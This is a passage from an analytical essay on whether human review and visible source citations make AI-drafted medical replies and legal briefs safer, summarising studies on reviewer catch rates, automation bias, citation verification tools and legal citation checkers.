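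The false-comfort argument also has a moral side. Naito uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not really control. The nurse with 36 seconds per draft would be one, because the record will show the nurse's approval if the patient on warfarin bleeds.

Imperfect review still prevents some harm, since Biro's physicians stopped about a third of the faulty drafts. But relying on review can weaken other safeguards. A clinic that trusts its nurses to catch errors may decide against software that compares each draft with the medication list, or may accept a less accurate tool. If reviewers catch a third of the faulty drafts but the new tool produces 50% more of them, as many reach patients as with the original tool and no review.

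Neither side has measured how much complacency a review requirement causes. Biro's survey suggests that the danger is real, since most of the physicians thought the drafts were safe. Complacency still seems a poor reason to drop the requirement. A better response is for the clinic to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, with planted errors if necessary, and rely on review to catch no more than that. To decide whether to use the tool at all, the clinic would also need to know how often the same physicians make serious errors in replies they write themselves, which Biro's study does not show.

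### Can a reviewer make a better model's answers worse?

Another objection is that reviewers may do harm even when they work hard. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, putting a doctor in charge of correcting it will probably make the results worse. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they rely on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that combining people with AI improved on people alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also cite research on algorithm aversion, a tendency to override algorithmic advice that is strongest among highly trained experts.

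Several trials have compared doctors who use AI with the AI alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 physicians on written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, so the physicians who used it gained little of its advantage.

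One explanation for the earlier trial's result was that the physicians didn't know how to use a chatbot. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), therefore built a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case separately from the clinician, then showed where the two agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. They tested it on 70 clinicians, using the earlier trial's cases and scoring. Clinicians with conventional resources averaged 75%. Those who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own averaged 85%, and those who saw it afterwards averaged 82%. The AI alone averaged 87%.

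The last gap is small and not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that the clinicians either worsened or improved on the AI's performance. Comparison with the 2024 trial suggests that much of the loss came from how doctors worked with the software, which a designer can change.

In the study by Everett and colleagues, when clinicians saw the AI's opinion after committing to their own, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. But the AI's opinion may not have been fully independent, because the model seems to have anchored on what the clinician had told it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to check her argument may likewise find that it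 agrees with her because of what she told it.

The most detailed evidence on how reviewers lose useful AI advice comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025). The paper uses 100 real cases in which a general physician had asked a specialist for advice, and specialists rated the possible actions in each for benefit and harm. In a randomised study, 101 US physicians wrote management plans with conventional resources, with GPT-5.4, or with any tool they liked. AI improved their plans, but the assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often introduced errors of omission by leaving out valuable recommendations that the AI had given them.

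The physicians also contributed appropriate actions that the AI had missed. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had included the AI's good suggestions, the combined plans would have been better than those of either the physicians or the AI. This is an upper limit, because physicians at work have no panel of specialists to identify the good suggestions. Depending on the model, the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 3% to 25% of cases, and more than four fifths of the severe errors were omissions.

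Whether review helps on balance depends on a quantity that the earlier formula leaves out. Let *s* be the share of good drafts that the reviewer spoils. If she properly fixes every error she catches, review reduces the number of bad replies only when

*ed* > (1 − *e*)*s*.

With 5% of drafts faulty and a catch rate of one third, the nurse does more good than harm as long as she spoils fewer than about one good draft in 57. If the vendor cuts the faulty share to 1% and her catch rate stays the same, that limit drops to one in 297. Emanuel and his co-authors rightly argue that as models improve, a reviewer has less to gain and more to lose by changing their output, and models have improved a great deal since most of these trials.

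The formula counts every bad reply equally, though, and the errors a nurse introduces may be milder than those she removes. Deleting a useful tip about knee exercises matters less than catching the warfarin interaction. Most of the evidence also comes from written cases that contain the facts needed to solve them. The model's average score on such cases doesn't show what it would do when the medication list is out of date, which the nurse might know because she spoke to the patient last week. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the *JAMA* article makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Two of the article's four authors have commercial interests in AI care: one runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

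In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, responded by asking whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Most people probably wouldn't, but their reluctance is not evidence about which arrangement harms fewer patients.

A clinic can take the objection seriously and still keep review. It could ask its nurses to look for particular dangers, such as an interaction with a drug the software did not retrieve, and discourage them from rewriting advice just because they would have worded it differently. If a nurse disagrees with a draft on a clinical point, a pharmacist or doctor could decide.

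The objection is weaker for the court brief. Even a lawyer who is much worse than the model at legal analysis can look up nine citations without making the brief worse. She could do damage by cutting a sound argument she didn't understand, and that risk will grow as models get better at law, but it doesn't justify skipping the lookup.

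## What must visible provenance show, and how is it checked?

People use "provenance" to mean at least three things: a mark, a source link or a process record. The lawyer can look up nine citations only because the brief names its sources. The other kinds of provenance would not help her do this.

### A mark, a link and a record

A mark shows that AI wrote a text. It may be a notice, such as the disclaimer California requires on some messages to patients, or a hidden signal that only software can detect, which EU law now requires vendors to add. A mark applies to the whole text and would look the same on a safe reply and a dangerous one. A patient who learns that software drafted the advice about ibuprofen has reason to be careful, but the mark doesn't show her which sentences may be wrong.

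A source link connects a single claim to the part of the source that supports it. If a draft mentions warfarin, the link might open the warfarin entry in the patient's medication list.

A process record is the stored account of how an organisation produced and approved a text. It matters most to an assessor checking the work months later. A nurse reading a message on her screen rarely needs to know which version of the model drafted it.

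Of these, only the source link helps a reviewer decide whether a particular sentence is true. To do so, the link must have citation correctness, which means that the cited source supports the claim. Citation faithfulness means that the model drew on that source when it wrote the claim, and the nurse can check a dose without knowing whether it did.

### What a source link must reach

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and what she plans to do. Ordinary citations often show only that the source exists. Suppose the ibuprofen reply cites a web page on knee pain that gives the usual adult dose. The page exists and supports the claim, but it is the wrong source for a patient on warfarin.

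Where a source link should lead depends on the claim. "You take warfarin" is a statement about one patient, so its link has to open the entry in the patient's medication list and show when it was last updated. "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin" is a statement about medicine, so its link should open the relevant passage of a guideline or drug label. Neither source can replace the other, since even a good guideline doesn't show what a particular patient takes.

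In law, the link must lead to the authority in force on the relevant date. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, asks whether Brazil's constitution protected a right to housing in 1999. It did not, because an amendment added that right in 2000. A research tool that linked to the current text would show the lawyer a real provision that supports the wrong answer. The old and new versions share most of their words, so a search that ranks passages by similarity has no principled way to choose between them.

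The meaning of a provision can change while its wording stays the same. The presumption of innocence clause in Brazil's constitution has not been reworded since 1988, but binding decisions in 2009, 2016 and 2019 each reversed the previous position on whether a prison sentence may begin before the final appeal. A link to the clause alone would therefore mislead a lawyer who needs to know what it required in 2017.

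A link can also show too little of the source. For example, one item in the Brazilian constitution consists of the words "religious entities and temples of any cult" and a mention of their charities. The rule that the government may not tax them appears only in the lines above that item in the same article.

De Martim, who works for Brazil's Federal Senate, makes a theoretical argument and tests no products. But a law firm could easily turn the argument into a test before buying a tool, by asking for several provisions as they stood on past dates and checking what the links open. The brief opposing the motion to dismiss may have to cite the version of the statute in force when the events took place, while its precedents have to be good law on the day of filing.

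### One claim, four checks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how often a model gives readers enough quoted evidence to verify a clinical claim without opening another document. The Johns Hopkins University team had GPT-4o mini write 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each question, they gave 14 models the same guideline sections. Each model had to answer in two or three sentences and follow every claim with a short quotation copied from the section that supported it.

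One of the claims came from Claude Opus 5, which advised counselling a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The researchers put every claim through four checks, which they call a claim funnel because each check can only remove claims.

The funnel's first step is to find the claims. Software removes the citations and splits the answer into sentences, and a language model discards any sentence without a checkable clinical claim, such as an admission that the guidelines don't cover the question. The model keeps the aspirin sentence because it specifies a drug, dose, starting time and purpose.

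The next check is whether each claim has a citation. *Citation coverage* is the share of claims that have at least one. Zhang and colleagues credit a citation only to the nearest claim before it, so a model that puts all its references at the end of the answer gets credit for only one claim. The aspirin sentence passes because it has its own citation.

Then software searches the cited section for the quotation. It accepts exact matches, matches that differ only in details such as capital letters or dashes, and quotations that skip words with an ellipsis. *Verbatim compliance* is the share of citations that pass. A claim may have several citations, and each is counted separately. The aspirin quotation passes too, because the guideline contains the words "low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin to reduce the risk of preeclampsia".

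The last check requires judgement. A language model receives only the question, the claim and its quotations, and classifies the quotations as supporting all, part or none of the claim, or contradicting it. *Claim support* is the share of claims with a verbatim quotation that are classified as fully supported. A lenient version also counts partial support. The aspirin claim is only partly supported because its quotation covers the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting time.

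The *certified claim rate* combines these checks. It is the share of all claims that have at least one verbatim quotation and full support from what they quote. If *v* is the share of claims with a verbatim quotation and *s* is the strict claim support rate, then

certified claim rate = *v* × *s*.

Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims and attached a verbatim quotation to 645 of them, so *v* is 98.0%. The quotations fully supported 244 of those 645, so *s* is 37.8%, and the certified claim rate is 37.1%. The aspirin claim is among the other 401, which had genuine quotations that did not fully support them.

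### How 14 models performed

The last column of the table comes from a further run in which Zhang and colleagues changed one instruction, asking for a passage that supports every point the claim makes instead of a short passage.

| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Certified claim rate | Certified claim rate with the changed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
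| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99.8% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.5% | 60.3% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.9% | 59.2% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.5% | 36.4% | 46.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90.2% | 36.3% | 47.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% |
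| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 55.2% | 21.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 8.3% |

The bottom three are small models that often failed before the last check. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed the wording it was supposed to copy, and GPT-4.1 mini tended to put its citations at the end. The other 11 quoted accurately for at least 90% of their claims, and they differ in how much of each claim the quotation covers.

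When a quotation did not fully support the claim, the model had usually added a detail, as with the 12 weeks. More rarely, the model made a recommendation sound firmer than it was in the guideline, applied it to a wider group of patients, or presented an association as a cause. Quotations very rarely contradicted the claim.

Claims can be true even when the certified rate is low. Zhang and colleagues searched the sections that each model had read for the missing evidence. For Claude Opus 5, they found it in 316 of 345 cases, which would raise its share of supported claims to 85.1%. The model had usually read text that supported the extra detail but had not quoted it. A nurse relying on the quotations alone could confirm fewer than four in ten of its claims and would have to read the guideline section herself to check the rest.

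The request for short quotations caused part of the problem. Changing that instruction raised the certified rate for Claude Opus 5 by 17 percentage points, but its quotations still failed to cover nearly half of its claims. A hospital buying such a tool should therefore test it with the vendor's actual instructions, since a rate measured with other wording could be quite inaccurate.

Models can also score higher on this measure by leaving out details. Claude Opus 5 writes longer sentences than GPT-5 mini, and they contain more details that need support. Length doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5.4 also outscored Claude Opus 5 on sentences of similar length. If Claude Opus 5 had omitted the words about 12 weeks, its aspirin claim would have been fully supported, but the patient would have lost a useful instruction. A vendor that tunes its tool to maximise certified claims may produce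 drafts that are easier to verify but less complete.

The percentages also depend on the judge. The main judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreed with each of two human annotators on about 90% of a sample of 70 claims. When Grok 4.3 judged the claims instead, the share of quoted claims with full support dropped from 79.0% to 65.9% for GPT-5 mini and from 37.8% to 29.6% for Claude Opus 5. The gap between the two models remains large under both judges, but the exact figure of 78.3% is less certain.

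The researchers wrote their questions from the guidelines, so an answer always existed. Real questions would probably be harder, because a patient may ask about something no guideline covers. Zhang and colleagues also stress that a verifiable claim can be wrong, for example because its source is out of date. Their library contains a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease and a 2026 guideline on cholesterol. If the newer one had replaced a recommendation in the older one, a model could quote the old advice word for word and still pass every check.

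### What has changed since SourceCheckup

An earlier project, SourceCheckup, checked statements against the whole cited source instead of a quotation. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, put 800 medical questions to seven models and evaluated 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of the answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

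The preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Mistral Medium and Gemini Pro. The models without web access gave a valid web address only 40% to 70% of the time. The version of GPT-4 that searched the web did not invent addresses, but nearly half of its answers contained a claim its sources did not support.

Invented web addresses therefore come mostly from tools that cite from memory. By 2026 most models could also copy a passage accurately when given the text. Citations that only partly support a statement have been a more persistent problem. The shares of supported statements for GPT-4o (70%) and GPT-5 mini (78.3%) don't measure progress, because the tests differed. GPT-4o's statements were checked against whole web pages, which are far more likely to contain support than the single short quotations used for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini also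 had easier questions.

Designers can guarantee that every sentence in a generated summary links to a real source passage. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes news-summarising software that first extracts claims from each article, together with the exact words that support them, and locates those words in the article. A model then writes the summary and must end every sentence with the identifier of at least one extracted claim. The software deletes any sentence without a valid identifier, so the guarantee holds however poorly the model performs. In a human study, this cut the time people needed to verify a claim by a factor of 3.4.

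Guan cautions that the linked passage may not support the sentence, since the software can misread an article or merge two claims that differ slightly. In a comparison, attaching links before writing guaranteed that links existed but did not make them more accurate than attaching them afterward. A vendor that promises "every sentence has a source" may be guaranteeing only that the links exist, so a hospital should ask whether the vendor also guarantees that the sources support the sentences.

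### Links to the patient's record

Clinical notes and reports are harder to link to their evidence than replies to patients, because much of that evidence is not text. A radiology report is based on images. A scribe's note is based on what people said during a consultation, so its links would have to open the right moment in a recording or transcript, for as long as the hospital keeps one.

*Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) describes how a system could make such links. When a radiologist measures a 7 mm nodule in the lung, the software stores the measurement, the image it came from, and the matching measurement from the previous scan. The sentence about the nodule in the draft report then links to all three. A separate component looks for contradictions, such as a finding on the left that the conclusion places on the right. The radiologist reviews and signs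 the result. The paper is from a company, Xylemed, and presents a design but no clinical results.

Kazemzadeh and Naderi's most useful observation is that normal findings may have nothing to link to. A sentence reporting that the lungs are clear, unlike one reporting a nodule, has no single object to point to. For normal findings, they would rely on templates, consistency checks and the radiologist. The patient reply has the same problem. If a draft states that the patient has no drug allergies, it can link to her allergy list, but an empty list may mean only that nobody asked her.

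If a draft arrives without links, software can look for the evidence afterwards. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for summaries of hospital stays. The system splits both the summary and the notes in the patient's record into simple statements. For each statement in the summary, it retrieves the most relevant facts from the record and uses a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to judge whether they support the statement, fail to support it or don't address it.

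In one example, the patient was a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. According to the AI-written summary, doctors had put him on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact found nursing notes recording that they had done so for a procedure, and marked the statement as unsupported. A clinician skimming the summary could easily have missed the error, because the patient did have both septic shock and a breathing tube, and only the connection between them was wrong.

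To test the system, 25 clinicians judged 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians judging each statement. This took them 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. At that speed, one clinician would need more than an hour to check the 30 statements in the bile duct summary, which gives hospitals a reason to want software to do it.

VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on up to 92.7% of statements, while the clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5%. Chung and colleagues suggest that the software is better than the average clinician at this task. The comparison somewhat favors the software, because a consensus of three people contains fewer slips than one person's verdict and is therefore easier to match.

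Overall agreement is also a poor guide to how many errors such a system catches. In the bile duct summary, VeriFact marked 27 of the 30 statements as supported. If those verdicts were right, a program that always answered "supported" would have been right 90% of the time without catching any unsupported statements. Agreement among the clinicians themselves fell to between 31% and 34% on statements that at least one of them judged unsupported, partly because that group includes every statement on which one clinician dissented from the other two. A hospital would need to know what share of the truly unsupported statements the software flags.

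VeriFact treats the record as true, so it would approve a summary that repeats a mistake from an old note. It can also raise false alarms when the record is incomplete. The test data came mainly from intensive care and lacked notes from other wards and outpatient clinics, so a doctor's correct statement about an earlier clinic visit might have had nothing to match. In this study, the same model wrote the AI summaries, split them into statements and judged them, so if it misread a certain kind of note, it could make an error and then approve it. Using a different model as the judge would reduce that risk.

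*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a similar method for general medical answers, which checks each fact against passages from reference documents. For the ibuprofen reply, a clinic would want to check claims about what the patient takes against the chart and claims about what is safe against a guideline.

### Five faults in a legal citation

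A legal citation contains several claims. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) illustrates its parts with *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The case begins on page 762 of volume 997 of a series called the Federal Reporter, the passage the lawyer relies on is on page 767, and a federal appeals court decided the case in 1993. The sentence in the brief adds a claim about what the court held, and any of these claims can be wrong while the rest are right.

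Liu and colleagues identified five types of fault in real court filings. A checker can find the faults in the first two rows of the table with only a database of cases, but needs the text of the court's opinion to find the others. The percentages are the shares of each type that their best-performing system found, as reported in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* in May 2026 and in the paper's October version.

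| Fault | What it takes to detect | Found (May) | Found (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A search for the reference | 100% | 100% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | A search, then a comparison of names | 97.1% | 100% |
| The page reference is wrong | The opinion with its official page numbers | 18.2% | 52.8% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | The opinion, and a search for the words | 82.6% | 95.2% |
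| The brief misrepresents the ruling | The opinion, and an understanding of what the court decided | 84.0% | 83.2% |
| All faults | | 82.8% | 84.4% |

The test of citation checkers that Williams describes uses 1,300 short texts, which the researchers call LePhantomCite. A thousand are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used generative AI. The researchers inserted errors into many of these. The other 300 are statements by language models about what particular cases decided. In one excerpt, the original brief correctly described officials as acting under a statute about the District of Columbia, but the altered version says they acted under the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment. The reference still leads to a real case about the right subject, so a lawyer who only confirmed that the case exists would miss the change.

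The researchers ran their systems on 390 of the texts. The best system was GPT-5 working as an agent, which could take up to 30 steps before giving its answer, such as searching the free database CourtListener, opening an opinion or searching the web. It also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, including a reference to volume 216 that should have been volume 276.

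The perfect score for non-existent cases is probably a little inflated. The researchers created those errors by combining names of law reports that do not exist with random volume and page numbers. Chatbots tend to invent more realistic citations, with a real series and a plausible volume, which are harder to distinguish from real cases missing from the database.

### Why page references are so hard to check

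Liu and colleagues attribute the 18.2% to a lack of access rather than ability. The official page numbers of American court decisions come from commercial publishers. Free databases often contain the text of an opinion without these numbers, so software that has the whole opinion still cannot identify which words appear on page 767. A lawyer with a subscription to Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two main commercial services, can see the numbers and check the page in seconds.

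In the October results, with the same free sources, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 19% of the wrong page references and GPT-5 found 53%, the lowest and highest shares, so the choice of model also seems to matter. However, the scoring counts an error as found if the system flags the citation for any reason. GPT-5 may have flagged some of the 53% for other reasons, without detecting that the page was wrong.

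Lack of access also causes false alarms. About a tenth of the citations in the original briefs were missing from CourtListener, mostly because they used Westlaw's or LexisNexis's own numbering. GPT-5 wrongly flagged about a quarter of the correct citations that it could not find there. A weaker model flagged about two thirds of them, apparently because it treated a citation's absence from the database as proof that it was invented.

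Overall, about 41% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged in the October results contained an error, so a lawyer using it would investigate roughly three false alarms for every two real faults. About 76% of the flags from Claude Code, a commercial agent running Claude Opus 4.8, were right, but it found only 63% of the faults. Since the lawyer has to check every citation in her brief anyway, she would probably prefer GPT-5 as a second check because it finds more of the faults. A court clerk screening hundreds of filings might prefer Claude Code because it raises fewer false alarms.

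GPT-5 ran out of steps on more than a third of the excerpts, even though half of them contained no more than two citations. Full briefs would test these systems harder. The longest one the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

Restricted access to case law hurts people without lawyers most. Liu and colleagues report that commercial services can charge up to $100 for a single search, which a tenant fighting an eviction would struggle to justify. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and a tribunal there has remarked that confirming a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". An American judge can't reasonably assume that checking is so easy. Making the official text and page numbers openly available would help tenants, clerks and software, and it doesn't depend on better models.

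### Authorities that are real but no longer good law

None of the five faults covers a case that a later court has overruled. A brief that relies on such a case misstates the law even if it cites the case correctly, quotes it exactly and describes the ruling fairly. CourtListener has no information on whether a precedent is still good law, so a checker that relies on it is unlikely to detect the problem.

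Commercial research tools have made this error despite having large legal libraries. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) describes a test of more than 200 legal questions, which produced the error rates of 17% to 33% that Williams cites. One tool presented the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. The tool's source was real but out of date, as in de Martim's example of the right to housing.

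In that account, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect or misleadingly sourced answers more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research more than 34%. The researchers counted an answer as a failure if it described the law wrongly or if it was "misgrounded", meaning that it described the law correctly but cited a source that did not support it. A lawyer who already knows the law may see that a misgrounded answer is correct and never notice the bad citation. If she then files a brief that includes it, her opponent could attack the citation.

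The vendors have revised these tools since 2024, but newer general-purpose models have not always been better. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The first GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did significantly worse than those GPT-4o models, hallucinating 6.57% of its citations. If each citation carried that risk independently, a brief with nine of them would have a 46% chance of containing at least one hallucination.

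## Do visible sources help reviewers judge correctly?

Physicians answer more questions correctly after seeing an AI's answer and its sources than they do alone. But sources help much less when the AI is wrong, which is when a reviewer is most needed. If a source seems to support the AI's wrong answer, physicians often abandon their own correct answer for it.

### An experiment with cited answers

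In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a retrieval system for skin diseases. For this experiment, CORA answered multiple-choice questions by searching clinical guidelines and a textbook, and cited the passages it had used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each worked through 16 questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and finally kept or changed their own.

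Over the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved and only one got worse.

The table covers the decisions in which only one of CORA and the physician was right at first. It groups them by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | A passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
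|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: she adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: she kept her right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Without this split, the physicians seem about equally good at adopting correct advice (64.3% of the time) and resisting incorrect advice (64.6%). A hospital that saw only these overall rates would not know that its physicians followed the incorrect advice in 15 of the 23 cases where it came with a convincing source.

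The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for resistance is 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it.

The result is also an association, because the physicians rated the support themselves after seeing CORA's answer, and the researchers did not assign it at random. A physician who doubted her own answer may have read the passages more generously than a confident one. A physician's initial confidence would then explain both the rating and the final decision. Chanda and colleagues propose a better test that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that merely match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages.

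Nobody in the experiment saw CORA's answers without citations, so it is unclear how much of the 12-point gain came from the sources. Some could have come from the answers themselves, or from a second look at the question.

### Why a convincing citation can mislead

When most of the physicians thought that a passage supported CORA's answer, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% on the other questions. A physician who is right 71% of the time on her own therefore has good reason to trust answers that appear supported. But if she does, she will also accept the 7% that are wrong despite a convincing source. Those errors are the hardest to catch because they lack the usual warning sign, a source that doesn't seem to support the answer.

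A passage can be about the right disease or drug but lack the fact needed to answer correctly. For example, a nurse who finds the drug and dose in a linked guideline on knee pain may feel that she has checked the draft. Without the link, she might have looked at the patient's chart and seen that the patient takes warfarin. Chanda and colleagues suggest that such a citation may be more dangerous than none. This is plausible, but testing it would require a group without citations.

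Conditions in the experiment differed from those in a clinic. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge the text rather than its reputation. A respected name could make a wrong answer even more persuasive. Software highlighted the sentences relevant to the question, which may have made checking easier than it would be in a long, unmarked document. The researchers also used only questions for which CORA had classified its search results as sufficient, whereas a patient may ask about something that no guideline covers.

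Poor citations also led physicians to reject good advice. In the right-hand column of the table, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25 times. The physicians' final answers were right in 40 of those 75 cases, but would have been right in 50 if they had always adopted CORA's answer. By these counts, CORA alone was right in 87.5% of all 736 decisions, about five percentage points more than the physicians who used it. A tool that gives correct advice but quotes the wrong part of its source will therefore lose some of its value, because careful readers will reject the advice.

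### How often do people open the citations?

The physicians using CORA had to rate every passage, but people seldom look at sources when they don't have to. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 members of the public to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one or five, depending on the group. Some participants got relevant links, while others got random ones taken from other people's questions.

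Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, though relevant links increased trust more. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The study counted a citation as checked if a participant moved the mouse over its number, which displayed the web address. By that measure, participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%).

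The small effort of checking citations may have affected participants' trust. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. However, people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check its citations.

The participants were ordinary internet users with nothing at stake, and they reported their trust without having to act on it. A nurse who is accountable for a reply would probably open more links. Still, citations can reassure people who never look at them, so a hospital can't count links alone as a safeguard.

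### Passages or explanations?

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check an AI's work. They gave 162 members of the public details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search had ranked as most relevant, and the third saw an AI-written explanation of why the detail was right or wrong.

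| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Details accepted | Judgements correct | Errors caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it. Correct judgements are true details accepted plus errors caught, and accepted details are true details accepted plus errors missed. Subtracting accepted details from correct judgements therefore gives errors caught minus errors missed. For the explanation group, the result is 80.8 − 86.5, or −5.7 for every 100 details. Since about 30 of every 100 details were errors, the group caught about 12 and missed about 18.

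The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly because people with an AI explanation accepted nearly all the true details, which offset the many errors they let through. The harm is therefore not visible in overall accuracy alone. People with an AI explanation also trusted the AI that had extracted the details more than the other groups did.

The researchers had told the explaining model to justify each detail, including the false ones, but it sometimes pointed out the error instead. A model that argued both for and against a detail might do less damage. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. Checking may not take less effort if the reader must also verify the explanation.

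A short passage can leave out information the reader needs. For details that summarised several parts of an article, people with the full text were the most accurate, although their lead over the passage group was not statistically significant.

### Showing the evidence claim by claim

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed display, which splits both the AI's answer and its source papers into individual claims and matches them. Claims in the answer link to their evidence, and red cards show relevant source claims that the answer left out. These cards could help reviewers notice omissions, which ordinary links do not reveal.

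Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers edited two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary source links. Their trust in the AI averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the links, but they did not edit significantly more with PaperTrail. The similarity between the draft and the final text averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the links, where 1 means the two were essentially the same.

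Participants found PaperTrail harder to use, and more than half mentioned a lack of time. The researchers had suggested 20 minutes per draft, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The nurse with 36 seconds per message would have even less time to act on her doubts.

The researchers measured how many words people changed, not which mistakes they corrected, so the experiment does not show that PaperTrail failed to help people catch errors. Someone who added one vital sentence about warfarin to a long reply would score almost the same as someone who changed nothing. The experiment does show that a fall in stated trust is poor evidence of more thorough review.

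### Does it help to answer first?

Another way to reduce automation bias is to make reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, such steps have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three of them failed in a 373-participant experiment on assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that users often found the most effective designs frustrating, which would tempt a busy clinic to switch them off.

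The physicians in the CORA experiment all committed to an answer first, but they still abandoned most of their correct answers when a wrong answer seemed to have support. Committing first gives reviewers an answer to compare with the AI's, but they still have to decide which to believe.

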